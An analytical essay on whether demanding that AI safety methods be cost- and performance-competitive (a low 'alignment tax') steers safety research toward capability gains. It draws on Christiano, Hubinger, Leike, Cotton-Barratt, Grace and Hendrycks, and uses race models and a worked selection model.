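# Whether requiring AI safety methods to be competitive steers safety research toward capability gains

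## What it means for a safety method to be competitive

Many AI safety researchers think a safety method must cost little and perform well, because developers will not use it otherwise. Critics reply that this competitiveness requirement favours work that mainly makes AI systems more capable and rules out slower designs that might be safer.

### The terms of the dispute

Paul Christiano's *AI alignment topics*, an undated note on research he hoped to fund, defines AI alignment as building systems that "robustly advance human interests". A system's general capabilities are its abilities across ordinary tasks, such as reasoning, prediction, planning and following instructions. Alignment and capabilities overlap. A chatbot that misses half of its instructions is less useful and harder to control, so a method that fixes this improves both.

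A topic page on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the alignment tax (or safety tax) as the additional cost of making an AI aligned, relative to an unaligned one. The cost may be money, computing power, time or lost performance. If the tax is measured in performance, then at 0% the aligned system does everything the unaligned one does, and a developer gives up nothing by choosing it. At 100% the aligned system is useless, which for practical purposes means that alignment has failed. A 100% tax in money, by contrast, only doubles the bill, and some developers might pay that. The tax is usually positive, but it can be negative if the safety method makes the system perform better or cost less, in which case even a developer with no interest in safety would want it.

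The same page credits Christiano with distinguishing two ways to deal with the tax. The first is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The second is to reduce it, by making existing algorithms easier to align or by speeding up work on algorithms that are already easy to align. The competitiveness requirement is part of the second approach.

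A capabilities externality is an increase in general AI capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety research. It often accompanies a negative alignment tax, but one can occur without the other. The tax is measured by comparing one system with and without a method, while the externality is what the research adds to AI at large. For example, a team might develop a safety method that slows down every model, and in the process discover a cheaper way to train models of any kind. The method would carry a positive tax, but the research would still have made AI more capable. Christiano had this side effect in mind when he restricted his funding to "differential progress", meaning work that may advance AI in general as long as it advances alignment more.

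### Secure, competitive and scalable

In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano (2017) gathered earlier ideas into three requirements for any solution. It should be secure, meaning that it works acceptably even when an adversary controls part of the system's environment. The system may perform poorly in those conditions, but it should never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while people keep physical control of the hardware and the training. The solution should also be competitive, adding as little overhead, performance loss or restriction as possible compared with an AI built without regard to safety. Finally, it should be scalable, meaning that it keeps working when the underlying learning methods become much more powerful. A hand-written reward function probably fails this last requirement, since a sophisticated enough system will exploit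 any gap between the function and what the engineers wanted.

Christiano began his discussion of competitiveness by remarking that avoiding unsafe AI is easy, because one can build a spreadsheet instead. He therefore focused on how much one gives up for safety. Ideally, an aligned system would be as efficient and capable as the best AI that could be built by any means. It would need no extra engineering for each new domain and not much more data or computation, and it would not require or rule out particular techniques. Because the comparison is with the best rival of any design, a safety method can become uncompetitive even if it needs no more resources than before. This would happen if someone invented a faster kind of model to which the method did not apply.

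He also gave a more exact test, under which an alignment strategy succeeds if its additional costs are sublinear, meaning that they grow more slowly than total spending. The share of resources going to alignment research and run-time overhead then falls toward zero as systems become more powerful. For example, if a project spends T in total, a method that needs five times the square root of T passes the test, but one that always needs a tenth of T fails because its share never shrinks.

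| Total spending (T) | Cost of P | Share for P | Cost of Q | Share for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 100,000 | 10% |

P passes the test and Q fails, although P costs five times as much as Q at the smallest scale. A developer planning next year's model cares only about the row of the table that matches that model's scale, and if that is the top row, Q is the better choice. The test is about the long run, so a method can fail it even when many developers would accept its current cost.

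Christiano meant these demands to be restrictive. He wrote that they narrow the range of research substantially and that most research programmes are very unlikely to meet them. An ensemble, in which the system acts only when many models agree, would probably need some compressed representation to remain competitive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, hoped to understand a model's structure well enough to be confident of its behaviour in new situations, but Christiano thought it almost hopeless to find a secure, competitive and scalable solution of that kind. He thought learning from human feedback was more promising, but in 2017 it did not meet the demands either, partly because human judgements are expensive to collect. The standard was a target for research that none of the approaches on his list had reached.

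### The argument from honesty

Christiano's first reason for so strict a standard is that it is easy to tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but very hard to tell how uncompetitive an uncompetitive method will turn out to be. For example, a proposal that forbids developers to use some technique X clearly fails the standard, since X may prove valuable. But whether the ban will reduce performance by 2% or 90% depends on how heavily future systems rely on X, which nobody can yet know. A researcher who likes the proposal will be tempted to guess low, and a strict standard removes the need to guess. Christiano defends security and scalability in the same way, arguing that people too easily conclude that things will probably be fine when the future is uncertain. He adds that a method that works across all the techniques people can foresee is more likely to work with those they cannot.

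This argument concerns self-deception rather than the market, so it would hold even if every developer willingly accepted the overhead of safety. But if nobody can distinguish an overhead of 2% from one of 90% in advance, a researcher who drops every method that fails the standard will drop some that would have added almost no overhead. A strict standard protects against undue optimism about high-overhead methods but makes undue pessimism about low-overhead ones more likely, and Christiano doesn't estimate how often either happens. His argument is also strongest when the overhead is unknown. Once a method runs on a real model, people can measure the overhead for that model, and only the forecast for later, stronger systems remains a guess.

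His second reason is that a developer that is alone in using an uncompetitive method may lose ground to less cautious rivals, so adoption of such methods depends on coordination among companies and countries.

### Different kinds of competitiveness

A safety method can be competitive in one respect but not in another. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance, cost and date. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, and cost-competitive to the extent that it is cheaper to build or run. It is date-competitive if developers can create it sooner than rival systems, or not much later. After briefly searching the AI Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers publish, Kokotajlo concluded that people who used the word "competitive" usually meant performance, sometimes cost, and sometimes both.

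Which of these matters depends on the contest, and Kokotajlo sketched several. In one scenario, a single system passes some threshold and then improves so quickly that its owners gain a decisive advantage. The date then matters far more than cost or performance, and a project whose AI is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer. In another, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, and cost and performance decide the outcome while the date hardly matters. In a third, a few powerful factions struggle for control through propaganda and alliances, and each needs the most capable AI advisers it can get, almost regardless of price. One safety proposal, impact regularisation, modifies an AI so that it avoids having large effects on the world. Kokotajlo suspected that such systems could compete in the gradually changing economy but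 would do badly as advisers to world leaders, because an adviser is useful only for the effects it has. He called these judgments "mere hot takes", and they are more useful for explaining the distinctions than for ranking the methods.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) splits competitiveness into two conditions. A training procedure is training competitive if a team, or a group of teams, with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead completely. The resulting system is performance competitive if it would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. Read literally, both conditions are looser than Christiano's ideal, because a team may give up part of its lead for safety, and the system has to do those jobs but need not match the best AI that anyone could build.

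Hubinger assessed each proposal on these two conditions, and also asked whether people would want a system to pursue the training objective and whether training really produces a system that does. One of his eleven proposals is imitative amplification, in which a person answers questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate the answers the pair produce, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. Hubinger thought that imitating human language, with some gains in efficiency, would likely be training-competitive for general decision-making but not for fine motor control. The resulting model's performance depends on whether people can always break a hard problem into easier ones. If some important problems need a flash of insight that can't be reached this way, the model will fall short even if it is training-competitive.

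Hubinger also had his own reason for caring about competitiveness. Doing nothing is very safe in the sense that it can't directly cause a catastrophe, but he rejected it because it leaves the world no better off than it would have been by default. He thought a safe system had to be good enough to reduce the danger from other systems, for example by helping with further alignment research or by showing other developers how to build safely. A system could be useful in this way and still cost much more than its rivals.

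The same method can be competitive by one definition and uncompetitive by another. In a hypothetical method called double-checking, a developer runs two more copies of a finished language model over every answer to look for signs of harm before the user receives it. Training costs no more and the checks take a week to set up, so the method is training-competitive in Hubinger's sense and date-competitive in Kokotajlo's. If an answer costs one cent and each check costs another, the price triples and the method is not cost-competitive. It is performance-competitive for drafting a contract, where a short delay does no harm, but not for steering a car. Whether it passes Christiano's test, which requires alignment's share of the total cost to keep falling, depends on how large the checking model will need to be. If it must always be as large as the model it checks, alignment will always take two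 thirds of the running cost, and the method fails. If today's model can keep checking its successors, the two checks will still cost two cents when an answer costs a dollar, about 2% of the total, and the share will keep falling.

### Whether the standard is necessary

*Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* reappeared on the forum LessWrong in January 2019. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who later joined Google DeepMind, commented that its three demands looked very hard to satisfy and did not seem strictly necessary for a good outcome. As he understood the underlying strategy, researchers should aim for something they know to be sufficient and weaken that aim only when they meet a fundamental obstacle. He worried that an aim could be impossible without anyone being able to find this out. Researchers might pursue provable robustness for years without achieving it or discovering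 why they couldn't, while the systems that developers actually train turn out to be robust enough never to fail catastrophically. Most of the researchers' work would then have been useless.

Shah's example concerns security, but the same reasoning applies to overhead. Researchers could spend the same years looking for a method with no overhead when developers would have accepted 10%. He was somewhat tentative about this view, which rested on pessimism about conceptual thinking as a way of finding fundamental obstacles, and he granted that such thinking had been very important in a few cases. The view also fits his broader optimism. In a later interview for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, the host described him as believing that catastrophic misalignment will probably not happen.

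Christiano's essay had already answered part of this objection. He wrote that it is very hard to know beforehand what is possible, that he saw no fundamental obstruction yet, and that the goals might need only slight weakening. If an obstruction does exist, he argued, understanding it in detail would itself be valuable, since researchers could direct their work better and societies could prepare institutions for a world without a fully satisfying solution. This reply works if failure is informative. If someone proved that every safe system must sacrifice some efficiency, governments would know what they have to plan for. But the reply offers little in the case Shah raised, where the search yields neither a solution nor a proof. Neither man had evidence about which kind of failure is more likely.

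### Two separate criticisms

Shah's complaint is about wasted effort, but the critics at the start of this dispute allege harm. They make two claims, which require different evidence. The first is that the requirement favours work that adds capability, since a method with a negative alignment tax meets any limit on that tax. Double-checking could become such a method for some customers: if the extra copies also catch arithmetic errors, developers may adopt it for the accuracy and treat the added safety as a bonus. The second claim is that the requirement rejects safer designs, which give up speed, autonomy, performance or an early release date in exchange for a claimed gain in safety.

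Requiring safety methods to be competitive could push research toward capability, and it could lead researchers to abandon safer designs, but either claim can be true without the other. If the slower designs are no safer than ordinary models with good checks, the requirement might still push research toward capability, but no safer design would have been lost. If the methods that pass are filters that add little overhead and leave general capabilities unchanged, the complaint about capability would be mistaken, but researchers might still have abandoned a slower design that was safer. Measuring a model's general capabilities with and without a safety method helps to settle whether the method adds capability. Showing that a rejected design would have been safer requires comparing the safety of the designs themselves.

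## Why a costly safety method may go unused

Christiano's second reason for wanting competitive safety methods is that developers may not use methods that make their AI less efficient. If nobody knows how to build an AI that is both as efficient as possible and reliably under control, developers who want to keep control must give up some efficiency, and some will give up more than others. By default, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe, or from someone who wants an unaligned AI. If efficiency brings customers, money or military power, cautious developers will fall behind, and the obvious way to catch up is to become less cautious.

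Coordination could prevent this. A government could make every developer invest adequately in alignment, or restrict the kinds of AI that anyone may deploy, so that nobody profits from skimping. Christiano thought that enforcing such rules would be difficult even within one country. Enforcing them across borders is harder, because a less prudent country may overtake one that holds its own AI industry back. Even a developer that cares about survival has reason to invest too little in safety. *Sociotechnical AI safety* (Krueger, 2023) describes safety from extinction as a common good, since each developer pays for its own precautions while everyone shares the benefit.

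Christiano expected society to be able and willing to sacrifice some efficiency for safety, but a larger sacrifice makes the coordination problem harder. A treaty that requires each signatory to give up 3% of its performance is easier to keep than one that requires 60%. Reducing this sacrifice, known as the alignment tax, therefore also helps get people to accept it. He developed this in Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, where he argued that any solution needs both technical and social progress, but that strength in one can compensate for weakness in the other. If developers could build AI that was both efficient and safe, the most serious concerns would disappear however badly society coordinated. He thought most of the value came from a "good" technical solution, rather than from a perfect one or one that was merely not terrible.

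### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts a similar argument into mathematical form. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

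A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth es, so the expected gain is εes/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal, at

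s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if μ is at least en.

The risk of disaster is 1 − s. When e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2, so the risk is 50%. With five teams, each chooses s = 1/5, which raises the risk to 80%.

A team's choice of safety level depends on what it knows about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest team always wins and sets its safety level at Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. When μ = 1, averaging over the teams' possible capabilities gives the following risks of disaster.

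| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. Additional teams usually raise it, except when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

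The same model can represent a safety method that lowers a team's score by less. Suppose total safety takes k points off the score instead of 1. Dividing every score by k gives back the original model with μ/k in place of μ, so teams that know nothing about capabilities choose s = μ/(ken). With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, halving k from 1 to 1/2 raises s from 1/2 to 1, which is total safety. With five teams, k must fall to 0.2, a fifth of the gap between the weakest and the strongest possible team, for s to reach 1. The teams become safer although their motives and number stay the same, as supporters of the competitiveness requirement hope, and k doesn't have to reach zero. Armstrong and colleagues drew a similar practical lesson, suggesting that research should favour approaches to AI in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

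These results rest on the strong assumptions that only the first AI matters, every precaution slows a team down, and no customer, regulator or treaty punishes recklessness. They also assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The model cannot represent a safety method that makes the AI work better, because s can only lower a team's score.

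### What other assumptions do

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who must decide when to deploy an AI. Deployment costs the leader I and succeeds with probability π. A successful AI is worth V, of which the follower receives a share S. A failure costs each player D, whoever deployed the system. The expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

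Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. The player prefers to lead once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. If I = 1, π = 80%, D = 10 and S = 0, a player will deploy once V exceeds 1.25, although deployment has a positive expected value for that player only when V exceeds 3.75. Raising D to 100 moves the break-even point to 26.25 but leaves the deployment threshold at 1.25. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

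Changing the payoffs changes this result. If the follower receives 40% of the prize, a player with D = 10 waits until V reaches 6.25, when deployment begins to benefit the two players combined. A penalty of 20 that falls only on a player who deploys an unsafe AI has the same effect, because it appears in only one of the two lines and so cannot cancel out. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral of the required size against a global catastrophe, but a smaller penalty would still delay deployment somewhat.

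The cancellation also depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy anyway, and just as dangerously. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both players can still choose whether to race. In that model, when the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first, neither player gains by racing if the other holds back. The prospect of a larger catastrophe therefore deters players who have not yet begun to race, but has no effect on those who are sure their rival will go ahead.

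### Three kinds of tax

In the race models, safety is a single quantity, and so is what a developer gives up for it. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described three kinds of alignment tax, or what a developer gives up to align a model. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the model. A development tax is the effort and money that go into alignment, such as researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to behave as its developer wants, into a sufficiently aligned one.

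Leike proposed measuring the performance tax as the extra computation an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but counting only the three extra attempts, as in the first example, gives 30%. This measure converts a lower test score into a computing cost, which a customer can compare with other costs.

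Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who reach a model through a programming interface can easily switch to another supplier. His example was DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released with conservative restrictions. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and gained more users. He noted that the products also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the restrictions were the reason.

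A developer with no rivals would still have reasons to avoid a method with a high alignment tax. A weaker model is worth less to customers, a high development cost discourages investment, and each day of delay loses sales to people who would have bought the unaligned version. Christiano likewise guessed that about a third of the alignment problem might remain without competitive pressure, because people would still want the benefits of AI quickly.

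The tolerable tax depends on what the AI is used for. Leike considered AI systems that do alignment research and do not compete for customers. Suppose the computation for this research would cost 1% of what it costs to develop the next model. A 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a developer might accept. He therefore thought that performance taxes of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable in such work, as long as they did not compound from one generation of models to the next. Delay would matter more, because alignment research has to keep up with capabilities. A single limit on the tax is hard to defend, because a method that is too costly for a chatbot might be acceptable in a research assistant.

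### A tax that changes with capability

A low or falling development tax for current safety methods is weak evidence of what their replacements will cost. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, added 5–20% to GPT-3's development cost. Most of that work would have cost about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The delay had also shrunk, from about nine months for GPT-3 to three months for a comparable result, because OpenAI could reuse data and code. But he warned that the same techniques will eventually stop working. InstructGPT relied on people to judge the model's answers, and once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, developers will need AI assistance to judge it. The tools for doing this well did not yet exist.

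*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes how the investment needed for safety can change as a technology becomes more capable. It defines the safety tax at each level of capability as the total investment needed to avert the danger at that level, divided by the total investment needed to reach that capability. Some problems are "once-and-done". For example, a builder who has learned to use fire-resistant materials can keep using them in larger buildings. Others are ongoing, like computer security, where new systems keep bringing new vulnerabilities. Many problems are a mixture, requiring a large investment until someone finds a solution and a small, continuing one afterward.

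Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for a typical dangerous technology to start low, because a weak technology can do little harm. He expects it to rise to a peak while researchers are still working out how to make the technology safe, then settle at a constant level once they have made all the important discoveries. He guesses that the peak for AI will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, and so far more capable than the models on which developers have measured the tax so far.

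He lists four features of the curve that affect how hard it is to coordinate on paying the tax, probably in this order of importance: the height of the peak, how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts, and the level at which the tax finally settles. A sudden rise is worse than the overall tax suggests. Suppose 100 units of capability investment require 5 units of safety, and 120 require 60. The overall tax rises from 5% to 50%, but 55 of the 75 additional units that developers spend must go to safety. A developer that had budgeted 10% for safety would have enough at the first point and far too little at the second. Christiano's sublinear test would not reveal this problem because it concerns only the far end of the curve, so a method can pass it and still be too expensive at the peak.

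Nobody knows where AI's curve lies. Cotton-Barratt adds that safety is a matter of degree, so each tolerated level of risk has its own curve. For a well-understood technology, the curves lie close together, and a little more redundancy makes it much safer. For AI they may be far apart, so developers could agree to spend 10% on safety and still not know whether the remaining risk was small or large.

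### Whether a small tax is payable

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thinks an alignment tax of 0% is too much to hope for, partly because an AI that waits for human approval will be slower and more expensive than one that does not. He expects advanced AI to come with something like a dial that trades safety against capability. He dislikes such dials but thinks they are inevitable, and that researchers should stop rejecting a proposal merely because it has one. Instead, they should ask how large the tax is under each proposal and try to reduce it. Above all, they should avoid a tax of 100%, which would mean that only unsafe AI can do the job. He regards getting everyone to accept the remaining tax as a separate, non-technical problem.

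This is a good objection to the demand for zero overhead, but most of the adoption argument still holds. Christiano also expected society to accept some overhead, and in the race model teams can reach total safety even though it lowers their scores. A supporter of the requirement can add that a dial leaves the decision with its operator. The model's variable s is such a dial, and teams under pressure turn it down. Byrnes has accepted that a dial is better if outsiders can audit its setting, since that would make rules about it easier to enforce. A method with more overhead and a visible setting might then be a better basis for an agreement than one with less overhead whose use nobody can verify.

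An alignment tax that a developer will accept may also leave less room for other precautions. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers as willing or able to sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. That limit is a developer's cost tolerance, the largest alignment tax it will accept. If the tolerance is 10%, a method with an 8% tax leaves 2% for everything else, so reducing its tax to 1% would be valuable even though the developer would already accept 8%. The essay cautions that this reasoning assumes developers choose precautions by how much safety they gain for the usefulness they give up, which they do not always do. For example, a company that adopts only the precautions the law requires will not necessarily add another when one of them starts to sacrifice less usefulness.

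### Whether developers have to race

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, disputes the premise that developers are trapped in a race. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares three simple games. In each, two players start with ten units of wealth apiece and choose whether to build, which costs one unit. In an arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In a "suicide race", everything is destroyed if anyone builds. In the third game, if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and a 50% chance that the arms race goes ahead. One player's payoffs are as follows.

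| What the players do | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

Building is always better in the arms race and always worse in the suicide race. With a 50% chance of destruction, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does, so two players who trust each other can both refrain. With these payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45%, match the rival between 45% and 90%, and never build above 90%. Grace stresses that the payoffs are invented, so these percentages do not carry over to real AI. But the example shows that the same ambitious players may or may not be in a race, depending on how dangerous they believe the technology to be. Tan's players know that the rival will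 build, so only the bottom two rows of the table apply to them.

Grace also argues that people often hold back valuable technologies. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food and trials of a vaccine against strep A. American regulators banned those trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification of people, despite having no explicit agreement against it and, she thinks, a competitive advantage to gain. She thinks coordination can come from shared information, stigma or similar local laws, and doesn't always require a world government.

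One reply is that few of these technologies promised the quick, decisive advantage over rivals that AI offers in the race models. Nuclear weapons came closer, and their history supports both sides, since several countries built them while many others refrained despite being able to. Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, thinks that regulation to slow AI would fail because voters, politicians and businesses like new technology, and that the attempt would turn AI researchers against people who work on safety. Grace answers that many AI researchers consider the technology dangerous, so asking for caution need not antagonize them.

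Grace goes further and argues that a developer may do better to invest in safety even while its rival races. In one of her models, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends everything on capabilities. If the other player switches from no safety work to only safety work, its chance of winning falls from 50% to zero, but half of the safety benefit passes to the rival. Given her other assumptions about what each side would do if it won, the player should still put everything into safety, because making the rival safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. This result depends on the rival using what the other player has learned. Cheap methods and general knowledge might spread this way, but if the research yields a method that triples the cost of running an AI, a rival that cares only about winning has little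 reason to adopt it.

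## How a cost test can select for capability gains

If developers won't use safety methods that make an AI slower, weaker or more expensive, researchers have a reason to drop projects that would produce such methods. Critics object that, through this selection effect, the remaining projects would tend to make AI more capable, whether or not any researcher wants that. Similarly, if a school admits everyone who scores at least 50 on an entrance exam, its pupils' average score will be above 50, although the school only required 50.

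### A model of the selection

A small model with made-up numbers shows what the effect depends on. Each proposed safety project has a safety gain, s, which is how much its method would improve the safety of a system that used it. It also has a performance effect, k, which is how much the method would raise or lower that system's performance. (Both letters stood for other things in the race model.) A method with a positive k has a negative alignment tax.

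Across all projects, s averages 1 and k averages −0.5, so the typical method makes a system safer and somewhat worse at its job. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them is −0.4, so methods with larger safety gains tend to reduce performance more, though with many exceptions.

Suppose researchers keep only the projects whose k is at or above a cut-off, c. The formula for a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with one end cut off, gives the averages for the projects that remain:

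α = c + 0.5

λ = φ(α) / (1 − Φ(α))

average k = −0.5 + λ

average s = 1 − 0.4λ

Here α is the distance from the average k to the cut-off. φ(α) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and 1 − Φ(α) is the share of projects that pass. λ is the average k of the projects that pass minus the average k of all projects.

A strict test that allows no loss of performance sets c at 0, which gives an α of 0.5, a pass rate of 31%, and a λ of 0.352/0.309, or 1.14. The projects that pass have an average k of 0.64 and an average s of 0.54. A looser test that allows a loss of up to 1 passes 69% of projects and gives a λ of 0.51. The table also covers the cases where s and k are unrelated or tend to rise together.

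| Test | Share that pass | Average k | Average s (correlation −0.4) | Average s (correlation 0) | Average s (correlation +0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| k of at least −1 | 69% | 0.01 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| k of at least 0 | 31% | 0.64 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.46 |

Since λ is always positive, the average k rises whatever the correlation, but the average s falls only if the correlation is negative. The test therefore favours capability as long as methods differ in their effect on performance. It favours weaker safety methods only if safer methods usually sacrifice more performance, which is plausible for methods that make an AI wait for human approval and less plausible for methods that stop it from making mistakes.

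Researchers often have to apply the test before anyone has built the method, so they must guess k. Suppose each guess is the true k plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The strict test then passes 36% of projects, with a true average k of 0.23 and an average s of 0.71. Poor forecasts weaken the selection because some safe methods that would reduce performance pass, and some methods that would improve it fail.

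A higher average k among the projects that pass does not by itself make AI more capable. Of 100 proposed projects, about 31 would pass the strict test. If researchers drop the other 69 without replacing them, the remaining 31 would have gone ahead anyway. The criticism holds only if people and money move from the rejected projects to new ones that pass. All 100 projects would then have a k of at least zero, compared with 31 before. This is a reasonable assumption about a field with a fairly steady number of researchers, but the selection alone doesn't establish it.

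### What developers will accept

A safety method helps only if someone uses it, so the value of the test depends on how much cost developers will tolerate. Suppose researchers always carry out 100 projects, replacing any that fail the test with others that pass. With the correlation at −0.4, the safety gains of the methods that developers would use add up to these totals.

| Test | Developers accept no loss | Developers accept a loss of up to 1 |
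|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 55 |
| k of at least −1 | 24 | 80 |
| k of at least 0 | 54 | 54 |

If developers accept no loss of performance, the strict test excludes no method they would use. It yields more than twice as much usable safety as the looser test, because researchers no longer spend time on methods that developers would reject. Capability gains also more than double, from 29 to 64. The balance between safety and capability in the methods developers use is the same under both tests, because developers would ignore any method that reduces performance.

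If developers accept a loss of up to 1, the strict test is a mistake. It excludes methods that they would have used and that are safer on average, which lowers the total from 80 to 54. The two tests give the same total when developers accept a loss of about 0.59. Two people could therefore agree about every safety method but disagree about the competitiveness requirement because one expects developers to accept a larger loss.

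### Safety gains that come with capability

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) explains the concern about capability with three imaginary models. Model A is the starting point. Model B scores higher than A on a safety measure but has the same general capabilities. Model C scores higher on both. A researcher who reports only the safety score would present both B and C as progress, but Hendrycks and Mazeika thought only B clearly was. C's extra capability is a capabilities externality, which could improve or reduce safety. A more intelligent model can foresee more accidents, but it can also do more harm if its goals are bad or if someone directs it to do harm. They compared this to the difference between intellectual and moral virtues, since a person can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind.

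One of their examples of a safety goal that can turn into capability work is teaching a model what its users prefer. Users prefer smarter models, so a model that learns to satisfy them on tasks such as summarising text and writing code may simply become better at those tasks. They raised this concern about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate higher. They suggested modelling lasting human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge.

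Another example is truthfulness, which they divided into accuracy, calibration and honesty. An accurate model has true beliefs, a calibrated one is as confident as it should be, and an honest one reports what it believes. Because accuracy is a general capability, they advised safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. A researcher who had to show that a truthfulness method improved performance would have an incentive to work on accuracy, because customers are most likely to notice it.

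Improving a model's capabilities can also improve its safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted image-recognition models by their accuracy and by their ability to detect anomalies, meaning inputs unlike those they were trained on. More accurate models generally detected anomalies better. A method that raises accuracy will therefore seem to improve safety, although it makes the model no safer than its accuracy would predict. Some other methods improved detection without much change in accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted safety research to make this kind of differential safety progress, which improves safety beyond what rising general capabilities would bring anyway.

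This point weakens the most favourable case in the model above. With a correlation of +0.4, the projects that pass the strict test have an average safety gain of 1.46, compared with 1.00 for all projects, but their average k is also 1.14 higher. If ordinary AI progress raises safety by 0.4 for each unit of performance, it would have produced the extra 0.46 anyway. The projects that pass would then produce no more differential progress than the rest.

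Hendrycks and Mazeika nevertheless accepted much of the argument from adoption. They listed the cost of safety features among the factors that affect whether a system is safe, because designers are more likely to include cheaper features. They also recommended research to reduce how much capability safety features sacrifice. This is consistent with avoiding capability gains. If someone reduces the performance loss from a monitoring tool from 10% to 2%, more developers can accept using it, and the underlying model is no more capable than before. The two aims conflict when the easiest way to make up for the lost performance is to improve the model itself.

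Their more cautious advice was to avoid general capabilities externalities as far as possible. In the selection model, a rough equivalent is to reject projects with large effects on performance in either direction. A test that allows k between −0.5 and 0.5 passes 34% of projects, about as many as the strict test. The projects that pass have an average k of −0.04 and an average safety gain of 0.82, compared with 0.54 under the strict test. If developers accept a loss of up to 1, 100 of these projects provide 82 units of usable safety, slightly more than under the looser test. If developers accept no loss, avoiding capability gains in this way reduces usable safety, because 100 projects provide only 31 units, compared with 54 under the strict test.

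### Methods that companies would pay for anyway

Companies have their own reasons to develop methods that improve performance. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, used this point to argue that safety researchers add little by working on such methods. He used "existential safety" to mean preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction. He scored research areas out of ten for how much new contributions would help existential safety, and separately for how neglected the areas were or would become. Some of his scores were as follows.

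| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability of AI systems and their makers | 8 | 7 | 5 |

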